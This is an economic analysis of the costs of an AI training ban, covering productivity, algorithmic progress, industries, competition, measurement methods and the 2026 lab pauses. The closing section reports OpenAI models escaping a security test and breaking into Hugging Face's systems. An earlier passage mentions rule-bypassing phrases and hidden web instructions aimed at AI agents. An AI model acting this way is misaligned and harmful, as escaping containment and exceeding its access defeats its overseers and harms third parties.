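The speed of the climb is the weakest part of the example. Arnon's inputs date from 2025 and rest on older experiments, some using GPT-3.5 and early versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, so they may understate how fast models improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer figures. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an AI evaluation group, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. A worker who is twice as productive needs half the time for each task, so these figures correspond to time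 savings of 29% to 50% for the workers METR surveyed and about 75% for Anthropic's staff. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high. Even so, some software teams may already have passed the 40% saving that Arnon expects decades from now.

If today's saving were 50% and the later one 75%, a freeze would forfeit a third of the later saving, a smaller share than in the table. But businesses would lose more money, 25 cents per dollar of labour cost instead of 15.

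Company-level evidence suggests that firms are adopting AI slowly. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of less than 0.66% over ten years, which the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes as deliberately conservative. If companies are this far behind the technology, most of the benefit of existing models is still to come, and a ban would not remove it.

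### What could still improve

Developers and their customers would have several legal ways to get more value from each use of a model. The cheapest is to build better software around it. A law firm can connect a model to its document archive, have a second copy check every citation, and break a long job into steps, each tested by an ordinary program. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to an insurer's claims or a factory's manuals, provided the law counts only the computing operations that fine-tuning adds.

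Developers can also use more computation on each answer, as reasoning models do when they write out intermediate steps before replying. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs more to produce. Chips freed from training by a ban would lower that cost. But models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, so a ban that covered post-training would limit this option to models that can already do it.

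The largest uncertainty is algorithmic efficiency, or how few operations training needs to reach a given capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods improved models as much between 2014 and 2023 as 22,000 times more compute would have, a gain of about threefold a year. Over a similar period, developers increased the compute in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year, so the two together made training about 13 times more effective each year. If efficiency kept growing at the same rate under a ban, progress would continue at about 40% of its former speed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

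It might not, because some methods help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of small model. The older kind, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time, while the newer Transformer, the design behind current language models, processes many tokens at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the LSTM would need several hundred times as much. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data both become more valuable with scale. By this estimate, they together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. At very small scales, the total efficiency gain may have been only twentyfold.

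Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, and that researchers might never discover some methods, because a method that looks useless in a small test can work well in a large one. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found the same division in small experiments. Methods that help at any scale improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times, while methods meant for large models made small ones worse.

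Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. He listed 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors used. A researcher could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with just eight H100 chips. Barnett counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at scale. He also gives a small tweak the same weight as the Transformer.

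The two findings are compatible. According to Barnett, the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁵ threshold. The Transformer's advantage grew as developers trained larger models. Under a training ban, researchers could still invent such methods, but developers would get only the gains that appear below the threshold. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will need about 10²⁴ operations, which either threshold considered here would still allow.

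Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a rate of progress of about 1.6-fold a year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. This may therefore be the most relevant rate, since a compute threshold limits the product of model size and data. At that pace, progress under a ban would run at roughly a fifth of its former speed. Better data would also bring some improvement, because filtering and cleaning data doesn't require an enormous training run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the data and model designs of 2019 with those of 2025. On a simple reading of the result, which Patel and Han call naive, most progress in those years came from better data.

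In the Penn Wharton example, if the saving per use rises in proportion to progress, and progress runs at these rates of between a fifth and two-fifths of its normal speed, the saving would reach 28% to 31% when it would otherwise have reached 40%. Users would then lose 22% to 31% of the later benefit instead of 37.5%. No study has confirmed that savings rise in proportion to progress, and the calculation applies only if the ban's threshold is at or above the level of the best existing models. With a lower threshold, legal training would first have to catch up with models trained before the ban.

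Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI systems could not yet fully make up for a halt in the growth of training compute by doing AI research themselves. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Progress would speed up without more training compute only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Even if they accept the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, they get only about 9%. Below the 15% threshold, progress continues but slows down. They also believe this productivity gain is rising, so a ban that began in 2028 might slow progress less than one that began in 2026.

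### What would go out of date

Search tools can supply a frozen model with single recent facts, such as a new tax rate. They are less useful when a change affects thousands of answers at once, as when programmers move to a new version of a language or a court overturns a long line of cases. A business would then have to send more background text with each request and pay for processing it, and the model could still give outdated answers.

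Security would also weaken, because attackers would have longer to study the same model. Someone who found a phrase that made a model ignore its rules could keep using it until the developer blocked it. The same is true of instructions hidden in web pages to mislead AI agents. Developers can respond with fine-tuning or with small filter models that screen requests, and both take far less compute than any proposed threshold. If a law also counted the original pretraining toward the threshold, however, only the filters would be legal.

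Defenders would be much worse off if other countries kept training. For example, a bank in a country with a ban would have to protect itself with old models against criminals using new ones from abroad.

### Software, finance, drug discovery and science

Industries differ in how much they have adopted AI and how much they would gain from better models. Arnon estimates each occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could automate, which is a rough guide to how large the benefit could be. The other two columns are judgements.

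| Industry | Exposure of the closest occupations | Left to gain from wider use | Dependence on better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 62.6% (computer and mathematical) | Moderate | High |
| Finance | 68.4% (business and financial operations) | High | Moderate |
| Drug discovery | 31.0% (life, physical and social science) | Moderate | Low at first, higher later |
| Scientific research | 31.0% (the same group) | Moderate | High in mathematics and computing, lower in the laboratory |

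The software industry would lose the most in the first few years. Programmers took up AI early, and a program's tests quickly show whether the AI's work is right, so each new model saves time within weeks. Epoch AI's *Contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase show signs of AI uplift* (2026) reports that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Better models and better habits in using them both contributed, and the figures do not separate their effects. Codex's developers are among the keenest users of AI, so a typical software department would have more left to gain from existing tools.

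Much of the finance work exposed to AI is clerical, such as answering customers, summarising documents and preparing reports, and early models already helped with these tasks. In studies Arnon reviews, an AI assistant helped customer-service workers complete 14% more tasks, and ChatGPT made people 40% faster at basic professional writing. Banks that have not yet made these gains are usually waiting for legal approval, data access or an audit trail, none of which requires a new model. Analysts who use AI to find an edge in the market would lose more if models stopped improving. But part of that loss would cancel out across the industry, because traders with an edge often profit at other traders' expense.

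A ban would have little effect on drug companies at first. Clinical trials take years regardless of which model chose the molecule, and many of the specialised models that design proteins or analyse genomes are too small for a ban to cover. Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters, and its training on about 9 trillion letters of DNA took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If general-purpose models would later have found better drug targets or run whole research programmes, the ban would delay medicines by years.

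The loss to scientific research is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and software, and more slowly in messier fields. Mathematicians and computational chemists would therefore lose a lot from a freeze, while a biologist waiting for cells to grow would lose less. In AI research, Anthropic compared AI and human choices about what to try next in a project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. A ban would stop such improvements. Arnon's projection leaves out AI's effect on innovation, so the 37.5% loss excludes what may be the largest cost of a long ban.

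In 2023, Brookings argued that a delay would do particular harm in education and access to legal services. That objection has weakened because models now on sale are far better than those of 2023, and a school or legal-aid office that has not adopted one would gain more from adopting a current model than from the next release.

### Slower job losses and more time to adapt

Some people would welcome part of the loss, because AI may reduce employment. Arnon finds that in the jobs AI could perform entirely, about 1% of the US total, employment fell sharply in 2024, to 0.75% below its 2021 level. Growth also slowed in occupations where AI could do 90% to 99% of the work. The timing fits displacement by AI, but a general slowdown in office hiring would look much the same. The executives in the survey above expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years but output by only 0.8%, which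 implies about 0.6% less labour.

A ban would stop only some of these job losses. A company that can already replace a clerk with an existing model could still do so, and if existing models spread faster, those losses could come sooner. Workers whose jobs only a better model could do would have more time before they could be replaced.

The time would be valuable if rapid change costs more than gradual change. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible and cite the "China Shock", a surge of Chinese imports in which many American manufacturing towns lost their main employers. Suppose the cost of job losses grows with the square of the number in a year, because vacancies and training places run short. If 100,000 workers lose their jobs over five years, at 20,000 a year, the cost is 5 × 20² = 2,000 units, counting workers in thousands. Over ten years it is 10 × 10² = 1,000, half as much.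 The saving would be smaller if the cost rose less steeply than this example assumes.

More time could help with more than jobs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who wanted development paced to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. Companies could use the time to fix insecure software, and governments to write rules and fund retraining. Otherwise, a ban would only delay the harm.

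The end of a ban could also undo some of the benefit. If researchers kept tripling training efficiency each year during a two-year ban, the first large run afterward would get nine times as much from each operation as the last run before the ban, and developers would also have newer chips. Users would then face several years of change at once, unless the government raised the threshold in steps.

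### Would a freeze protect the leading developers?

Critics say a slowdown would entrench the largest AI companies just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The leaders already have an advantage, which *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes to the structure of the AI supply chain, the economics of development and the industry's belief that "bigger is better". The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reports that the economist Francesco Bianchi finds it convenient for a market leader to ask for a freeze. Another economist, Luis Garicano, argues that open-weight models threaten the leaders' profits, and that fear of such models could lead governments to allow only "trusted developers".

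The opposing argument is that followers could catch up more easily if the leading developers couldn't train larger models. Followers know which methods worked, can hire people who used them, and can train their models on the leaders' published outputs. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It found that the compute needed to match an earlier level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025, far more than the usual estimate of 3. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the biggest developers have gained the most from new algorithms because they train at the largest scale. A ban would take away that advantage by preventing anyone from training above the threshold.

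Which argument is right depends largely on how the threshold compares with the compute used to train the leaders' existing models. If the threshold is 10²⁷ operations and the leaders' best models took 5 × 10²⁶, any follower with enough money and chips could legally match them, and the gap would probably close. But if the threshold is 10²⁵, the leaders would keep selling models that nobody else may reproduce with the same amount of compute, and followers would have to catch up by using compute more efficiently.

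| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations | Time to match a model trained with 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach, fixed size and data) | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3-fold (the usual estimate) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low end) | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high end) | 7 months | 1.1 years |

All the times assume a threshold of 10²⁵. The last two rows are probably too optimistic for a long ban. MIRI's figures include post-training and come from a period when followers could learn from a new and better leading model every few months. Under a ban, followers could learn only from the old models, which might be enough to match the leaders but would help little in overtaking them. Matching a 10²⁶ model therefore seems more likely to take two to five years than a few months, which is long enough for many smaller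 developers to run out of money.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators who want to prevent a given capability will have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. With efficiency tripling each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four. By then it would cover models the size of Evo 2, so the ban would also apply to drug companies and university laboratories. This is where the critics' case is strongest, because each reduction would make it harder for new entrants to match the leaders' old models, while the leaders kept what they had already trained.

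Exemptions could have a similar effect. A law that licensed a few companies to train above the threshold would protect them from everyone else, and a ban on publishing model weights would remove their cheapest competitors. A law that applied only to the largest developers would instead stop the leaders and leave their challengers free to overtake them.

Much also depends on whether other countries join. Brookings points out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, where companies would keep investing. Foreign developers would then overtake the American leaders, and no threshold in US law could prevent it. American businesses might still benefit if the government let them buy or download the new foreign models. Otherwise, they would be competing against foreign firms that had better tools.

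AI suppliers with equally good models would not necessarily have equal sales. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026). Some of that gap reflects distrust of Chinese suppliers and lower prices in China, but it also suggests that customers do not switch quickly just because a rival's model is nearly as good. If a ban froze model quality, developers would compete on price, reliability and how well their models work with customers' other software. Microsoft and Google already sell office software to most large companies, so they could do well even if their models were no better than anyone else's.

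### What users would pay

The cost of running models would probably fall at first, because labs would have spare training chips and software would keep improving. Efficiency gains of about threefold a year have made inference cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of these gains to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Training the small model would usually be legal under a ban, but costs would fall more slowly once small models could do most of what can be distilled from the existing large ones, because developers would have no better model to imitate.

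How much of the saving reached customers would depend on competition. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing for future models equalled nearly 60% of what its customers paid. If a ban eliminated all of that spending, the company could cut its prices by nearly 60% and have as much left over as before. But it would first have to get out of its contracts for training compute, and it would have little reason to cut prices that far unless a rival forced it to.

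If the ban's threshold were high enough for followers to catch up with the leading suppliers, competition would give customers nearly the same quality for much less money. If the threshold were low, the leaders could keep charging a premium for models that no newcomer was allowed to match. Businesses would then miss out on the improvements the ban prevented and also pay higher prices for the models they still had.

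## How can the effects of a training ban be measured?

A training ban's effect on chip orders, wages or anything else is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the ban. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so economists estimate it from share prices, from firms or countries the ban doesn't cover, or from a model of the economy.

### Share prices

An event study uses share prices to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a researcher need not wait years to see the profits themselves. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the standard method. The researcher uses earlier trading, often 120 or 250 days of it, to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is the part of its movement that the market does not explain:

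abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α is the share's usual daily drift when the market is flat, and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose a chipmaker has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If its shares fall 6% on a day when the market falls 2%, the market accounts for 3 points and the abnormal return is −3%. Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window, the days on which the news could have moved the price, gives the cumulative abnormal return.

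*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya, 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news and recommends keeping the window as short as possible. Longer windows let in more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day, a one-day fall must exceed about 6% to stand out from chance, and a five-day fall must exceed about 13%. MacKinlay calculated that a test on 50 companies has a 94% chance of detecting an abnormal return of 1% with daily data, but only a 12% chance with monthly data.

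Averaging over many events also reduces the noise. MacKinlay's main example covers 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. Good news raised share prices by an average of 0.97% on the day, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. A training ban would be a single event, and MacKinlay warns that tests on one observation are unlikely to be useful. Studying 30 AI companies at once would reduce the noise less than studying 30 separate events, because the companies would all react on the same day and be affected by the same other news. If their abnormal returns have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 2.2%, compared with 0.5% if they moved independently.

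AI companies are also a large part of the market. Suppose they make up 40% of the index and all fall by 5% on news of a ban, while other shares do not move. The index then falls by 2%. With a β of 1.5, the formula counts 3 points of the AI companies' fall as normal and gives an abnormal return of −2%, less than half the true effect. An index that leaves out AI companies avoids most of this error.

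The method works worst for laws. Politicians debate a rule for months, and prices adjust gradually as it becomes more likely. MacKinlay cites a study of merger regulation that tried to get round this by picking the dates when a rule's chances changed, and it found little. Even on a well-chosen date, the price reveals only a product:

price change ≈ change in the probability of a ban × loss of value if it happens

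A 3% fall in a company's share price could mean that a ban became 10 points more likely and would destroy 30% of the company's value, or that it became 30 points more likely and would destroy 10%. Telling these apart requires a separate estimate of the ban's probability, such as odds from a prediction market. The events being studied also have to be far enough apart to separate their effects on the price. In September 2026, Amodei's essay, the Sanders–Casar bill and Trump's dismissal of the warnings all came within weeks of each other.

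Share prices measure what shareholders lose. If a ban makes chips cheaper, part of Nvidia's loss is a gain for chip buyers.

### Comparing those affected with those unaffected

Difference-in-differences compares two groups before and after a rule:

effect = (change in exposed firms) − (change in unexposed firms)

If job advertisements fall after a ban from 1,000 to 700 at firms that depend on training, and from 1,000 to 900 at similar firms that do not, the estimated effect of the ban is a loss of 200 advertisements. This method uses the fall at the second group to estimate what would have happened at the first without the ban. It works only if both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the ban, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

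When a whole country imposes a rule, there may be no single country similar enough for comparison. A synthetic control combines several, with weights chosen so that the average closely tracked the affected country beforehand:

effect = outcome in the affected country − (w₁ × outcome in country 1 + w₂ × outcome in country 2 + …)

The weights on the comparison countries are usually positive and add up to one. Researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison country, as if it had imposed the rule, to see how easily chance could produce the result. With 19 comparison countries, the country that did impose the rule would still have a one-in-twenty chance of showing the largest of the 20 effects by luck.

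A synthetic control, which compares a country with a weighted average of others, would work better for a ban in the Netherlands than for one in the United States. The United States spends more on AI than any other country, so no weighted average of other countries could match its spending. Researchers could compare growth rates instead, but they would be assuming that much smaller AI industries grow in the same way.

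### A template: the American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. The policy did not restrict private, state or local funding. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how much American research the policy prevented.

Furman, Murray and Stern took 16 important stem-cell papers published before the decision and counted the later papers that cited them each year to measure how much new research built on them. A fall in American citations alone could have had other causes, such as the disruption after the attacks of 11 September or the growth of science in Asia. They therefore compared citations by American and foreign authors, then made the same comparison for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That field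 also took off in the United States in 1998, but the policy did not apply to it.

effect = (US change − foreign change) in stem cells − (US change − foreign change) in RNA interference

| Period | American research building on the core stem-cell papers, relative to the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower on average |
| 2007 alone | no statistically clear difference |

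Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards. Interviews by Furman and colleagues suggest that the leading universities replaced federal grants with private money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from federally funded research. Several states also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

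The measured effect depended heavily on the comparison group. Furman and colleagues decided against using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main control, even though it was the most similar field. Laboratories could switch to this research when embryonic work became harder to fund, so the policy affected it too. When they tried it as a control anyway, a clear difference remained only in 2002 and 2003.

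A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. But only 42 of those papers appeared in the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so the total mostly reflects the years after the recovery. The two studies agree about the later years, but the first is better evidence about the early ones.

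Vakili and colleagues also looked at restrictions closer to a legal ban. They grouped ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, whose tight constraints typically made at least some research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Those countries contributed to 11% of papers on these cells but 25% of papers on RNA interference. The law may not explain the whole gap, since public attitudes also differed and there were almost no papers from before the restrictions to compare.

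American laboratories could replace federal grants with donors' money, but private funding would not make a training run above the threshold legal. A recovery under a training ban would therefore have to come from smaller models, better methods or work in other countries.

### Tracing a shock through the economy

Comparisons between firms reveal who lost more than whom. Estimating the total loss requires a model of how industries depend on each other.

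Input-output analysis follows orders back through the supply chain. National statisticians publish tables of what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output. If x is the list of industries' outputs, A is that table and f is final demand (what households, governments, investors and foreign customers buy), then:

x = Ax + f, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up the original orders, the suppliers' orders, their suppliers' orders and so on. Suppose a ban cancels $60 billion of construction, cooling and power equipment, and each industry spends 50 cents per dollar of sales on domestic inputs. Total sales, which lobbyists often quote when they want a large number, fall by 60 + 30 + 15 + … = $120 billion. GDP falls by only $60 billion, because total sales count the same steel twice, once when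 the mill sells it and again as part of the finished building.

The tables also assume that every industry keeps using inputs in the same proportions and that idle workers find no other work. The method is therefore most useful for the first few months and tends to overstate losses after that.

Hulten's theorem concerns productivity rather than orders. In an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's size:

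% change in output ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in its productivity

The rule fails for large shocks to inputs that are hard to replace. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem gives them equal importance, but losing much of the electricity supply would obviously do more damage. What separates them is how their share of spending responds. When electricity is scarce, buyers spend more of their income on it, whereas a struggling Walmart would lose customers to other shops, as EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* explains. Baqaee and Farhi therefore improve the estimate by averaging the industry's share before and after the shock:

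% change in output ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × % change in productivity

For the oil shocks of the 1970s, this raised the estimated loss of world output from 0.23% to 0.61%.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is near zero, small differences in it have very large effects on output. In a simple example in the *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), energy accounts for 4% of production. Cutting its supply by 10% lowers output by 0.4% if the elasticity is 1, and by 10% if it is zero.

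Russia's cutoff of gas to Germany in 2022 tested such a model. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in March 2022, had predicted a "substantial but manageable" loss. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) puts that predicted loss at 1% to 3% of output in the first year, while studies funded by unions and business associations predicted 6% to 12%. Germany then used about 20% less gas, and its GDP fell by 0.4% and 0.1% in the two winter quarters. Moll and colleagues had helped make the low forecast, so they were not neutral. They acknowledge that observed GDP does not show what would have happened without the cutoff, but point out that a 12% loss would imply that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%. That rules out the highest forecasts but does not confirm the lowest ones. Geerolf (2023), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach"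 and a Russian Gas Embargo*, argues that the method was strongly biased towards small effects.

Buying gas from other countries helped Germany, but no one could buy new models elsewhere under a worldwide ban. Prices also helped by showing firms where to save. Hassan (2023) notes in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that such predictions assume governments leave price signals in place. A ban would meet this condition if it let chip rental prices fall, but not if it froze chips in place or rationed them by permit.

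A training ban also differs from a gas cut-off because it prevents an improvement without reducing the existing supply. Suppose businesses spend 0.5% of GDP on AI, and the technology would have become twice as productive without a ban. By Hulten's theorem, the lost gain is about 0.35% of GDP. If businesses would have replaced other inputs with better AI and raised their spending on it to 2% of GDP, the averaged formula gives a loss of 0.87%. If they would have kept the saving and let their AI spending fall to 0.25% of GDP, it gives 0.26%. The cost of a ban therefore depends heavily on whether businesses would spend more or less on AI as it improved.

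### Long-run growth

None of these methods covers decades. For that, economists use growth models, which usually start by splitting growth into its sources:

growth of output = growth of productivity + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

A ban could slow all three terms, but the productivity term matters most in the long run. In more elaborate models, productivity depends on research, and research depends partly on AI, so a delay in AI also delays later discoveries.

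The estimated loss of output depends mostly on what happens after the ban ends. Suppose a five-year ban lowers productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, leaving output 1% below its previous path. If growth then returns to its old rate, output stays 1% below that path forever. With a discount rate 3 percentage points above the economy's growth rate, the total loss is about 30% of one year's GDP. If the economy instead catches up within three years of the ban ending, the total loss is only about 3.5%. No past ban on a general-purpose technology shows which case is more likely, so the modeller has to assume one, and the estimate differs almost ninefold between them.

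### Why the available evidence could mislead

Firms react before a rule takes effect. American stem-cell research output had already fallen sharply in 2001, even though the policy was announced only that August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues treat the uncertainty after the 2000 election as part of the shock, and accept that it may have discouraged research more than the policy itself did. With AI, anticipation could also push activity up. Suppose a lab normally uses 100 units of training compute a quarter, rushes to use 130 in the quarter before a ban, and then uses 40. Comparing the last two quarters gives a fall of 69%, but the fall from the normal level is 60%. The baseline should therefore come from before lawmakers began to take the ban seriously.

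A training ban would affect nearly every firm that uses advanced chips, which makes it hard to find a control group. A company that only runs finished models, for example, would gain from cheaper chip rentals, so comparing training firms with it would exaggerate the harm. Suppliers of ordinary construction materials would be less affected, but they resemble AI firms less and might have grown at a different rate even without a ban.

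A lab can time a voluntary pause for when it costs least, perhaps between two training runs or while it waits for new chips. It could not time a ban, so voluntary pauses probably understate what a ban of the same length would cost. They may also overstate the cost if a lab pauses because something has gone wrong, since customers or investors may punish it for the fault rather than the delay. The announcement of a pause can also be good news for the lab if it suggests that the unreleased model is unusually capable.

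The losses from a short pause cannot be scaled up in proportion to time to estimate those from a long ban. A year is about nine times as long as six weeks, but if users' losses start at zero and rise steadily, the total grows with the square of the time and is about 75 times as large after a year. Adaptation lowers that multiple, since the *Appendix to “What if?”* notes that firms find substitutes more easily over a longer period.

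When one country restricts research, some of the work can move abroad. Almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, and Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which scientists in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opening for their own countries. Such moves distort comparisons between countries. Suppose American and foreign developers each produce 100 units of research, and a ban cuts American output by 20, of which 10 moves abroad. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −30, because it counts the relocated work twice, but the world has lost only 10. Under a global ban nothing could move, so the world would lose all 20, and no country would lose its industry to another. Using a national ban to predict the effects of a global one would therefore overstate the competitive harm and understate the worldwide loss of research.

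### A research design for a future halt

Researchers should decide how to measure exposure before any ban, because afterwards they could choose a definition that gives the answer they want. For suppliers, a good measure is the share of revenue that comes from training, averaged over a year that ends before the bill's introduction:

supplier exposure = revenue from chips, rent or services used for training ÷ total revenue

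For businesses that use AI, the equivalent measure is the share of labour costs spent on tasks where recent model releases have measurably improved results. The usual measure, the share of tasks AI can do at all, would wrongly classify a company as highly exposed even if its current model already meets its needs. Researchers should publish both lists, along with the outcomes they plan to study.

They could then estimate, for each firm and month:

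outcome = firm's usual level + effect common to all firms that month + b × exposure + unexplained remainder

Estimating a separate coefficient b for each month shows how much more a fully exposed firm changed than an unexposed one. b should stay near zero until the ban becomes a serious prospect. If it starts to move when a committee approves the bill, that movement measures anticipation of the ban. If the ban ends on a fixed date, b should move back toward zero, which provides a second test.

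The common monthly effect in this equation absorbs anything that affects every firm equally, such as a general credit squeeze, so b measures relative losses and not the total. Researchers would still need an input-output or growth model to estimate the total, but they could use b to reject models that predict the wrong relative losses.

The data should cover prices, quantities and innovation, and collection should start at least a year before the ban.

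| Series | How often | Likely effect of a ban | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Weekly | Fall as labs release training chips | New chips also make old ones cheaper |
| Capital-expenditure guidance from hyperscalers | Quarterly | Falls as labs cancel orders | Signed contracts delay cuts, and totals include warehouses |
| Price per token at a fixed level of quality | Monthly | Falls at first | Discounts in large contracts are secret |
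| Time between model releases | At each release | Lengthens, after a delay | Labs can release models they trained earlier, or call a small update a new model |
| Job advertisements, by occupation | Weekly | Fall for training researchers and data-centre builders | Firms may stop advertising long before they cut staff |
| Patents, by how much compute the method needs | Yearly | Fall for methods that need large runs | Applications usually stay secret for 18 months, and labs patent little of what they know |
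| Labs' split of compute between training, experiments and inference | Monthly | Shifts towards inference | Labs classify reinforcement learning in different ways |

Chip rental prices, the share of computing used for inference, and the number of idle chips are more informative together. If rental prices drop briefly and the inference share rises, labs are using their spare chips for inference and the economy is losing little. If rental prices stay low while many chips sit idle, the loss is larger, and lenders to specialised cloud firms are at risk of losses.

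Capital-expenditure guidance could also show which of the direct-demand estimates is most accurate. The main example implies that worldwide AI capital expenditure would fall by about a quarter, while the case in which only final runs stop implies a fall of less than 3%. That difference is large enough to see in a few quarters of company reports, unless there is a recession or chip shortage at the same time.

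Researchers can also compare developers whose planned training runs fall just above the ban's threshold with those whose runs fall just below it. The ban stops only the first group's runs, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers would have to use plans filed before lawmakers chose the threshold, because developers would then shrink their runs to fit under it.

Labs rarely publish their plans or how they divide their compute, so collecting this information needs legal backing. A statute could require every developer near the threshold to report both confidentially to a statistical agency, starting a year before the ban and continuing after it ends.

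## What did the training pauses of 2026 cost the companies that made them?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed parts of their training four times in the second half of 2026. They disclosed few figures, so any estimate of the cost also depends on assumptions about how they use their computers.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs and sales of existing models |
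| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some security tests | Several weeks, and longer for some of the training | Other training and sales |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Sales and security work |
| Anthropic, winter | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Sales and probably most other research |

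### OpenAI's summer halt

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked the remaining work job by job.

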